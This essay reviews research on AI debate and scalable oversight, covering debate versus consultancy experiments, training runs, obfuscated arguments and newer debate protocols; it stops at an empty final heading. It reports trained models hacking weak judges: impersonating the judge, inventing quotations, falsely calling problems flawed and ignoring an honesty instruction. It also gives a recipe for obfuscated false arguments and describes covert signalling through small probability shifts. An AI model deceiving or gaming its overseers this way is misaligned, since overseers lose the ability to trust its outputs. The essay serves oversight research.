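In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This avoids forcing the model to lie, but it makes trusting the model look safer than it may be in future. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose on a sample of school maths problems, it argued for the correct answer over 90 per cent of the time. A judge who accepted every answer without checking it would have been right just as often.

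They therefore proposed measuring how much a model gains by telling the truth. Let p₁ be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing a model argue for it, and p₀ the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing a model argue for that. The score is

log p₁ − log p₀.

If a judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. In a test on 100 maths problems, where the debaters had a calculator and the judge, GPT-4o mini, did not, debate scored higher than every alternative. Consultancy scored lower than having the judge answer alone, apparently because the consultant could persuade the judge during their conversation. The test was small and used only one judge model, but it suggests that debate sometimes beats consultancy because consultancy performs so poorly.

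### Hidden stories

The first experiments with stories were two studies that Parrish, Bowman and colleagues published in 2022. In both, people argued for different answers and other people judged. Neither one round of argument nor two made the judges significantly more accurate.

Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with stronger debaters, hiring half of New York University's debate team. Judges who couldn't read the story did significantly better after debates than after consultancies, and their confidence better matched their accuracy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in the consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence. But debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in the 2023 study.

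Khan and colleagues (2024) got language models to debate well enough by prompting stronger models more carefully and sometimes having a model write several arguments, then keeping the most persuasive. Human judges again did better with debate than with consultancy. More importantly for training, judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning. In consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate, although Michael cautioned that the model acting as judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time.

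In all these experiments, the debaters could find the sentence that settled the question and the judge could not. Debate helps less when the judge can read the story too, so much of its benefit may come from finding evidence rather than from exposing bad reasoning.

### A critic who knows more than the judge

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a DeepMind paper, tested debate with weaker models judging stronger ones. The tasks included mathematics, code and logic, where no text was hidden from the judge. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller than in the story experiments, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Judges were somewhat more accurate when the debaters were stronger. These results led to Shah and colleagues' complaint that models judged debates badly.

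Debate now seems able to help even when the debaters have no knowledge the judge lacks, unless being better at recognising a wrong answer counts as knowledge. Jain and colleagues had read the earlier evidence as showing that debate helps only when the debaters do have such knowledge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples. The stronger model wrote an answer. The same model then acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed with the answer and arguing for its view. The weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer was right.

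Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, in which the first model defended its own answer without a critic. They scored the judge by averaging its performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. Debate raised the score by about 14 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro on the puzzles, and by about 16 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. In one of the three pairs that did programming problems, debate raised the score by 14 points under one prompt and 7 under a simpler one. In the other two pairs, it made no measurable difference.

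Wherever debate helped, the critic was better at classifying answers than the judge was on its own. The judge also checked the critic's objections, for example by tracing how a program would run on an input that the critic claimed would break it. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge stopped checking. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from consultancy, which has no critic. With a critic, it did so in 16 to 31 per cent and mostly summarised what each side had said.

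Jain and colleagues found that human fact-checkers also relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. They used it more sensibly when they saw only its search results and evidence.

Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs, and the same two lacked both a good critic and a careful judge, so they couldn't separate the two effects. In a later version of their post *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), they added mathematics and described what separates success from failure as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Whichever mattered, debate helped their more capable judges and failed with the weakest ones, which probably needed help most.

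Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases whether or not they saw further arguments. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not help judges as much as debate did, so the improvement came from the critic and not just from more text. These results support the use of one good critique, but not of a long exchange. The critic was also free to agree with the answer, which made it more like a reviewer than an opponent who has to win.

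Extra rounds may matter only on harder problems. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found that more turns made no significant difference, and noted that under the 2018 theory, longer debates should help only with more complex classes of problem. A single failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong, but working through an argument with many layers takes more turns. Debate and amplification were both supposed to be most useful for arguments of that kind.

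### Human judges and model judges

People may gain more from a debate than models do. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of claims about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. About half the judges in the study started with a false belief of this kind.

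Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges picked a claim before and after reading the debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and it finished less than eight points above chance. The five human experiments produced 507 judgements, or about 100 each. With groups of that size, the final gap of nine points between debate and consultancy could easily be chance. Carro and colleagues report that the rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent is statistically significant, but that test compares judges before and after debate, not debate with consultancy.

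They also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which they describe as a transfer of the benefit. The rise was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the judges had corrected the wider belief.

Results for model judges were mixed. When researchers did not try to give the models false beliefs, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall than that of the human judges.

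Voting weighted by confidence raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but no method of combining model judges produced a significant gain. When similar models discussed a debate among themselves, minorities that started with the right answer switched more often than minorities that started with the wrong one. The pattern reversed when the models were more varied. These results are a problem for debate as a training method, because a model has to do most of the judging.

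### Training models to win

Researchers did not train a model to debate in any of the experiments above. The debaters were people or prompted models, and researchers sometimes kept the best of several arguments a model had written. Debate is meant to be a way of training a model, and training gives the model many more chances to find the judge's mistakes.

Anthropic tried this in 2023. Ansh Radhakrishnan, who had also led the experiment on splitting questions, described the work in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023). The debaters trained on questions about stories and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Radhakrishnan warned that some of this interim report was probably already out of date.

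Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used a similar set-up with a Llama model. They also trained a better-calibrated judge, to avoid the credulity that had complicated the comparison with consultancy. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. They tested several forms of consultancy, and a stronger consultant didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy in any of them.

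Michael pointed out that although debate had improved the judge's verdicts, nobody had shown that training on those verdicts made the model itself give better answers. Showing this required letting the model write its own answer instead of assigning it one of two.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) tested debate on competition mathematics. One copy of a Qwen model proposed a solution, another copy criticised it, and a weaker Llama model decided whether to accept it. The proposer became more accurate than one trained by consultancy, but less accurate than one rewarded by a program that checked the answers.

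However, the critic learned to get correct solutions rejected. It used harsh, emotive language and repeatedly called the solution inadequate without finding a real flaw. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct and then attacked it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge slowed this but did not prevent it.

The proposer kept improving while its judge got worse. Wells and colleagues suggest this happened because the proposer still does best by giving the best answer it can, even when rejection is likely. They advised against giving the gain too much weight, because they published results from a single random seed and had put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy. The critic won by exploiting the judge's errors, which is called judge hacking, and this may be a more important result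 than the gain.

### DeepMind's 2026 training experiment

The strongest test so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is like RLHF except that a model provides the ratings. The paper tests whether a critic can reduce reward hacking, which is gaining reward by exploiting errors in those ratings.

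The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was frozen during training, so it couldn't learn to resist new tricks. On its own, it solved about 67 per cent of the held-out test problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

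Each debate had three steps:

1. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, played by the same model, writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct.

The judge voted eight times on each debate, and each debater received their share of the votes. If Alice won six of the eight, for example, she would get 0.75 and Bob would get 0.25.

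In the single-player baseline, the judge read Alice's solution without a critique. For an approximate upper limit, the researchers also trained a model on verified rewards, where a program compared the model's final answers with the correct ones. In the other two conditions, they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
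| Single player with a model judge | 72.6% |
| Debate with the same judge | 74.7% |
| Verified rewards | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and verified rewards:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

A gain of two points is small. Kenton and colleagues cared more about what happened after the peak, when the baseline model's reward kept rising but its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy stayed near its highest level. Comparing the peaks therefore favors the baseline, because it assumes that somebody stops training at the best moment, and nobody would know when that was on tasks without known answers.

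The researchers also tracked whether the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones. Plain accuracy can hide a failure here. Suppose Alice is right on 75 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of her right answers and 90 per cent of her wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 70 per cent of the time, but they carry no information about which answers are right. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

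MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1 and the judge in the example scores 0. The score fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer under debate.

The transcripts show how the baseline model fooled its judge. Alice began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90 per cent of her solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 per cent of the way through. She also declared problems flawed and used authoritative language in place of proof. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Late in the debate runs, Alice did not impersonate anyone,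 but she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

Training the models to win overrode their instructions. One prompt told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so at first but rarely by the end, because a critic who concedes loses reward. The same effect was useful when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Early in training she sometimes revealed the instruction, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later she learned to ignore it and solve the problems. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a goal learned in training may be much harder to remove than a line in a prompt.

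### Keeping the critic from winning every time

The first attempts at DeepMind failed because Bob learned to exploit the judge's preference for long answers. With no limit on length, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. If Bob wins whether or not Alice is right, Alice gets no reward for being right and can learn little from the debate.

Kenton and colleagues solved this with a word limit and a penalty for going over it. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept training stable. At 150 words, Bob started to use bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, but Alice's accuracy held up. The limit also makes it harder for an honest critic to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think judge hacking is the default outcome of training by debate unless developers restrict the players.

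Results were worse with a weaker judge. In one experiment, the judge had to answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning first. Bob then bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Adding a third turn, in which Alice could reply, raised her accuracy almost to the level reached in two turns with the normal judge, though she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

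Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that further arguments changed almost nothing. Their critics were not trained to win and seldom made up objections, so a reply had less to correct. DeepMind found no benefit from the third turn with the normal judge either.

The evidence also conflicts on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) replaced training with selection. The researchers sampled up to 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoured those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made the model win more often but answer less accurately. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, a fixed critic was no better than no critic, and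 Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the model it critiques.

Training gives Alice thousands of chances to learn what a fixed critic misses, far more than picking the best of a few dozen solutions does. That could explain the difference, and Arcadia Alignment also suspected that a better critic might become worthwhile if the solutions were optimized harder. But its experiment covered only 28 selected questions, and DeepMind's runs with fixed critics were preliminary.

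Debate also closed less than half of the gap to verified rewards. This may be partly because Bob could recognise errors but not convince the judge of them. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when the researchers trained him on known answers, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The task made persuasion difficult because the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. Even if Bob found a faulty step, the answer might still be right, and the judge had to solve the problem to find out.

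The result has other limits. Kenton and colleagues ran the baseline three times, debate four times and verified rewards once. They estimated a 99.9 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this was overconfident because the calculation treated several attempts at one problem as independent. Debate also took longer to train, partly because only half of each batch went towards improving Alice's solutions. All the problems were in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. A judge may find it much harder to resist a persuasive critic on questions of values or policy.

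Matching the rewards to a theory doesn't guarantee a good result either. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained models on a newer debate protocol and took care to follow its theoretical assumptions, but still report misaligned incentives.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | People | People | No debate | No significant gain |
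| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Student debaters | People who could not read the story | Consultancy | Debate better |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Prompted models | People and models that could not read the story | Consultancy | Debate better, and more so with stronger debaters |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Prompted models | Weaker models | Consultancy and answering alone | Smaller gains over consultancy, no consistent gain over answering alone |
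| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Prompted models | Weaker models | Open consultancy | Better in three of five pairs |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Prompted Claude Opus 4.5 | People and models | Beliefs before the debate, and consultancy | People improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, models mixed |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Trained Llama model | Trained model that could not read the story | Several forms of consultancy | Only debate improved the judge as debaters got stronger |
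| Wells and colleagues, 2026 | Trained Qwen model | Weaker Llama model | Consultancy and verified rewards | More accurate than consultancy, but critic exploited the judge |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Trained Gemini model | Weaker, frozen Gemini model | Single player and verified rewards | Peak of 74.7%, against 72.6% and 77.3% |

### Would amplification have done as well?

No experiment in the table compares debate with iterated amplification, and we know of no direct test elsewhere. Several of the experiments show that a judge does better with help from a strong model than without it, but amplification also provides such help. The results therefore support debate over an unaided judge or a one-sided consultant, but they don't show that debate is better than amplification, the other 2018 proposal.

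The same experimental method could be used to compare debate with amplification. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues described a general test called sandwiching, in which non-experts use a model to answer hard questions and experts then check how well they did. They considered it suitable for any method of scalable oversight, including amplification. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also named amplification as a rival to debate and built software that other researchers can extend to new methods, but their experiment tested only debate, consultancy and two simpler baselines.

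The hidden stories would suit a test of amplification well. A person who can't read the story could split the question into parts, and separate copies of a model that has read it could answer each one. It would be harder to decide how honest the copies should be. In most of the story experiments, researchers forced one debater to defend a wrong answer. If every copy answered honestly, amplification would have the same unfair advantage as a consultant who already prefers the truth, but if some copies lied, the person would have no opponent to expose them. A fair test would have to vary how often the copies lie and whether their lies are consistent with each other.

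The closest thing to a comparison between debate and amplification comes from two alternatives that failed in DeepMind's 2026 experiment. In one, Alice had to write her solution as short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Her accuracy peaked below the baseline's and then fell quickly. In the other, the judge chose the better of two solutions, and Alice learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. Amplification can use both small steps and comparisons. But in this experiment, a single model that was trying to win wrote all the steps, and the judge had no copies of a model to consult when it compared solutions. The results show that small steps and comparisons don't protect a weak judge by themselves, but the experiment didn't test the independent help that amplification is supposed to provide.

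## What if neither debater can find the flaw?

If neither debater can find the flaw in a false argument, the judge may be unable to tell it from a true one. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments. In 2020 they reported that dishonest debaters could often build them, and said they had no fix. This weakened the case for debate at OpenAI, although amplification probably has the same problem. Theorists have since designed debates in which obfuscated arguments don't help a dishonest debater win, but some true arguments also fail in these debates.

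### One false step in a hundred

Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is false. The answer follows only if all 100 are true. Bob knows from his own reasoning that the answer is wrong, so there must be a false step, but neither he nor Alice can tell which one it is. Bob can honestly say only that each step has a 99 per cent chance of being true. If he picks one at random for the judge to check, he finds the false step 1 per cent of the time.

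Now suppose Alice's answer is right, all 100 steps are true, and Bob is dishonest. He can say the same thing, that there is a mistake somewhere and he doesn't know where. The judge again sees a long argument and a vague doubt, and the step they check is almost certain to pass. If the judge starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely, one passed check raises the chance that Alice is right from 50 per cent to 50.25 per cent. After 50 different steps have passed, the chance is still only 67 per cent.

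No simple rule solves this problem. If the judge sides with Alice whenever Bob can't name a mistake, long false arguments win, but if the judge sides with Bob, anyone can defeat a long true argument by claiming to doubt it. The judge could check all 100 steps, but Barnes and Christiano point out that somebody who can do that doesn't need a debate. Both debaters could instead write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

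### How to build such an argument

A dishonest debater doesn't have to know where the error will end up. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Say Alice has to defend a false claim X. She picks some other statement Y that seems about 50 per cent likely to be true, and replaces X with two claims:

1. Y implies X.
2. If Y implies X, then X is true.

Together, these prove X. Since X is false, exactly one of them is false: claim 1 if Y is true, and claim 2 if Y is false. Anyone who doesn't know whether Y is true can't say which. Alice can then split each claim again, using a new Y each time. A true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After seven rounds she has 128 claims, and one of them is false.

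The debater picks a subclaim that an honest person might well make. It should probably be true if her answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues for the subclaim, argues that it supports her answer, and repeats the process. She ends up either defending something true or holding a collection of substantial false claims, from which she can easily argue for a false conclusion.

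Barnes and Christiano also use the example of RSA-2048, a huge number whose two prime factors nobody has found. A fast test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some value and none above it. Bob, the honest debater, knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably say which, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that a mistake in the test's proof would be much easier to find than a factor.

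### What happened in the physics debates

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail when good play takes too much computation, and the 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. But Barnes and Christiano were surprised that people could create such situations in ordinary language while debating physics.

As far as the researchers could tell, somebody could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, including those about melting icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They drew each argument as a tree and saw no easy way to find the flaw except by looking at every node. Even at the first few splits, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

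The researchers looked for a way to distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones. Both kinds were long, and a single error could ruin either. When the researchers drew two honest arguments as trees, each had about 30 nodes with less than half of it drawn. The largest disagreement at the ends of the branches was between probabilities of about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. Asking whether an argument matched the way the debater had reached its belief didn't help either, because an honest expert who relies on intuition also has to construct a different argument for a layperson.

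Barnes told Filan that the researchers hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters could do this. They had come up with a number of arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a person could get good at making them with practice. She was pessimistic herself, but didn't think others necessarily had to believe it. In mechanics, she might notice that an argument was odd because it used forces where energy would be simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a normal argument looked like. A judge who knows little physics has the same difficulty with mechanics.

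The evidence therefore consists of examples that a few researchers built and assessed themselves. A reader asked in a comment on their post whether other experts could find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

### From debate to imitative generalization

OpenAI's researchers had hoped that debaters could examine a few parts of an enormous argument to show that the judge could trust the rest. Barnes and Christiano now thought that, for debaters with limited computing power, this worked only for problems in a class called MA, which is probably smaller than PSPACE. For these problems, one side writes out a complete proof, and a checker that may use random numbers verifies it in polynomial time. In practice, an argument would have to be small enough for someone to find a mistake in it, or robust enough to survive several mistakes. Barnes and Christiano believed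 that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

Part of the trouble is that people and models know things from experience that they can't justify step by step. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that an argument takes a messy approach. A similar feeling could alert Bob to an obfuscated argument, but he can't turn it into a claim the judge can check. In principle, he could split all the examples he has seen into two halves, state how well his intuition worked on each, and let Alice challenge one half. But a model doesn't remember its training data in enough detail to do this.

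Imitative generalization tries to give people access to this kind of knowledge. Barnes explained it to Filan using photos of dogs. Suppose every husky in a labelled set of photos stands on snow. An ordinary model may learn that snow means husky, and then mislabel a husky on grass. In imitative generalization, the system instead searches for a written guide to dog breeds. People judge how plausible each guide is before seeing the labelled photos, then use it to label them and see how well it fits. A guide that describes huskies as fluffy, wolf-like dogs beats one that identifies them by snow in the picture, even if both fit the photos. People then label new photos using the winning guide, and a model trains on those labels.

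For a serious task, the guide would be too long for a person to read, so people would need debate or amplification to help them assess it. Imitative generalization therefore added to these methods rather than replacing them. Barnes said they had no version that looked as if it would work. The hard part was finding a kind of guide that is as easy to optimize as a neural network but people can still understand.

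In April 2021, she told Filan that obfuscated arguments made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping". She had already stopped working on it.

### Does amplification escape?

Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might seriously limit amplification as well as debate. The reason, according to a reply under their post, is that amplification's equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer.

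Suppose a person wants to know whether a huge number is prime. A good way to decompose the question is to ask for a fast test, a proof that the test works, and the result. A bad way is to divide the possible factors into 100 ranges and ask a separate copy of the model whether each range contains a factor. Each copy searches, finds nothing and says no. If the number is not prime, nearly all of these answers are right, but the person combines them and wrongly concludes that it is. Both decompositions look reasonable at the top level, so the person might have to inspect the whole tree of subquestions to be sure which one to trust.

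In amplification's favour, nobody gains by hiding a flaw, since the copies have no stake in the main question. A bad decomposition would be an accident, and someone who knew about fast tests would avoid this one. In a debate, decompositions like this help Alice win, so she has a reason to look for them.

That advantage shrinks if amplification uses reinforcement learning, as Christiano expected it to in the long run. A model rewarded when people like its answers may learn to suggest decompositions that make wrong answers look good. A model trained by imitation can also do damage by accident, because it has to say something even when it doesn't know the answer.

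The copies could report how sure they are. If each of the 100 copies gave a 99 per cent chance that its range contained no factor, and the person treated these estimates as independent, the person would calculate a 37 per cent chance that there was no factor in any range. That would be a reason not to trust the conclusion, but the person would get the same figure even if all 100 answers were correct.

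The reply under the post promised a fuller explanation, but a later reader couldn't find it. That reader also asked whether this problem was the main reason interest in amplification had declined, and apparently got no answer. The argument about amplification is therefore only a sketch. If it is right, obfuscated arguments hurt both methods, but they also remove one of debate's particular attractions. An opponent could find the buried error in the thousand-leaf tree quickly because it knew where to look, but it doesn't know where to look in an obfuscated argument.

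### Making Bob state probabilities

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out her whole argument. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version a person can judge may be far too long for a model to write, even when the model's own reasoning is short. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore goes back to splitting up the question, but no longer relies on Bob to find the flaw. The UK institute's safety case sketch depends on some solution to this problem.

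Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the question into subclaims. She also says whether Bob's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. He might say, for example, that exactly one of them is false.
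4. The scoring rule compares Bob's last probability with what his new ones imply. Alice gains if he was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if he was wrong in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2. At the bottom, the score compares Bob's last probability with a person's judgement.

The debate between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. Alice has to point to a mistake in Bob's probabilities, whereas in earlier recursive debates Bob had to point to Alice's mistake.

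Take the argument with 100 steps again. Bob says that each step has a 99 per cent chance of being true and that exactly one of them is false. These numbers are consistent with his view that Alice's conclusion is wrong. Alice picks a step and says that 99 per cent is too low. Leaving aside the size of the stakes, she gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false, so on average she gets

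0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

If she says that 99 per cent is too high, she also gets zero on average. To average more than zero, she would have to know more than Bob about where the false step is. Irving has explained that she shouldn't, because the two debaters are the same model or similar ones, and Bob can look at Alice's thoughts or at the text she is working from. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

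Alice also gets a small starting reward that depends on how far Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. The main theorem shows that this is enough to make honesty pay. Here d is again the number of levels and ρ the argument's sensitivity to small errors. On nearly all questions, an honest Alice with suitable arguments can expect to score at least

1/ρ^{d+1},

whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice might use, there is also a Bob who keeps her average score to at most

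P/ρ^{d+1} + η.

Here P is the share of questions Alice answers correctly, and η is a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more. If η is negligible and Alice is right 60 per cent of the time, she gets at most 60 per cent of the score she could guarantee by being honest.

The theorem describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but his effort grows very quickly with q, the number of subclaims in each split. It contains the factor 2^{3q}, which is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10^90 for 100. Alice would therefore have to arrange the 100 steps in several levels, with only a few subclaims in each split.

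The theorem proves that a good enough Bob exists, but ordinary training would have to find him. The proof constructs him by a learning procedure, which nobody could run because the procedure needs the true answers to the subclaims.

### Arguments that one mistake can overturn

The protocol works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing. Suppose an argument has 100 steps that must all be true, and exactly one, chosen at random, is false. Each step then has only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion fails every time, so ρ is 100. For Alice's claim that 66 of 99 papers support her, ρ is only 4.

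Suppose all 100 steps are true and Bob is dishonest. He says the conclusion is certainly false but gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. His numbers are consistent, so Alice can catch him only on a single step, where he is off by one percentage point. The protocol compensates by multiplying the stakes by ρ at each level, so that what Alice gains when she catches Bob outweighs everything she lost earlier. But this makes the honest score small compared with the final stake. With three levels, it is 1/256 of that stake if ρ is 4, and one hundred-millionth if ρ is 100, which would be hard to detect in training.

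The protocol stops obfuscated arguments from winning, but Alice can also lose with a true argument if it is less stable than the protocol requires. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, this is unavoidable because the protocol can't distinguish true but unstable arguments from false ones. Barnes and Christiano had described the same difficulty.

How serious this limitation is depends on how often a stable argument exists. Alice needs only one, and training rewards her for finding it. If she has written a program, for example, she can provide so many tests that the program probably works even if Bob doubts each test a little. A mathematical proof is harder to make stable because every step has to hold. The theorists suggest checking mathematical subclaims with Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify, and reserving debate for claims that rest on many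 pieces of uncertain evidence.

The original version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and co-authored the July 2026 revision.

### A stronger guarantee for the same arguments

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* in October 2026. Li and colleagues' protocol, in which Bob picks subclaims at random instead of stating probabilities, handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but with better guarantees.

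Prover-estimator debate guarantees honest answers only on average over many questions. Its theory also assumes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds the best reply, which may depend on hers in a complicated way. In the newer protocol, following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable.

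If Alice's answer is right and she has a stable argument, she never loses, so a single loss shows that something is wrong. If Bob has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer in each debate, as in the scientific papers example, about 300 debates would give a 99 per cent chance of exposing it.

But the proof assumes that people always judge the final claims correctly. If they wrongly rejected 1 per cent of true claims, an honest Alice would lose about three of those 300 debates, so a single loss would not prove that she had been dishonest.

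Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because no other can do substantially better on the same argument. To be right with probability 1 − e, where e is below one half, Bob and the judge together need at least

(1 − 2e)ρ^d

checks against human judgement. For the argument with 100 steps, ρ is 100 and d is 1, so they need at least 80 checks to be right 90 per cent of the time. No cleverer rule for choosing steps can avoid this.

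The bound applies when the only way to find out how a person would judge a step is to ask them. Results like IP = PSPACE get around such limits because the checker can use the details of the computation. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, since this would more or less require reading the code behind it. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would help, or whether Bob could make better use of his ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Until someone finds such a method, debate still can't handle the long chains of reasoning that worried Barnes and Christiano.

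### Correct answers with another purpose

Even when a debate produces the right answer, the winner may be using the debate to tell the judge something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland et al., September 2026) gives the example of a debater that has to show a bridge is unsafe. The debater can do so honestly while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

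In their proof for doubly-efficient debate, Alice wins about as often as an honest debater if she shifts each of her stated probabilities by less than 1/(16d), where d is now the protocol's precision setting, not the number of levels. If each shift has size Δ and there are T steps, the information she reveals about a hidden yes-or-no question grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until there is nothing left to reveal. The proof assumes that the outcome of every step is uncertain, with a probability between 1 and 99 per cent.

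In the least sensitive case considered, d is 150, so Alice can shift each probability by less than 1/2,400. Δ²T would take nearly six million steps to reach 1, so this kind of signal would be very weak in a short debate. However, a real debater who chose its evidence freely might find easier ways to influence the judge.

Holland and colleagues would let Bob object when Alice's probabilities drift in one direction over the last W steps. In their analysis, an honest Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while one who steadily shifts her probabilities by 1/(d√W) or more wins less than 1 per cent of the time. Increasing W lets Bob catch smaller shifts. The guarantee covers only information sent through this kind of drift.

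Solving obfuscated arguments would not solve this problem. The prover-estimator paper lists information hidden in subclaims as an open question. A model in amplification can also choose among several correct subanswers, so it may have the same freedom, but Holland and colleagues prove nothing about amplification.

### Experiments too small to notice

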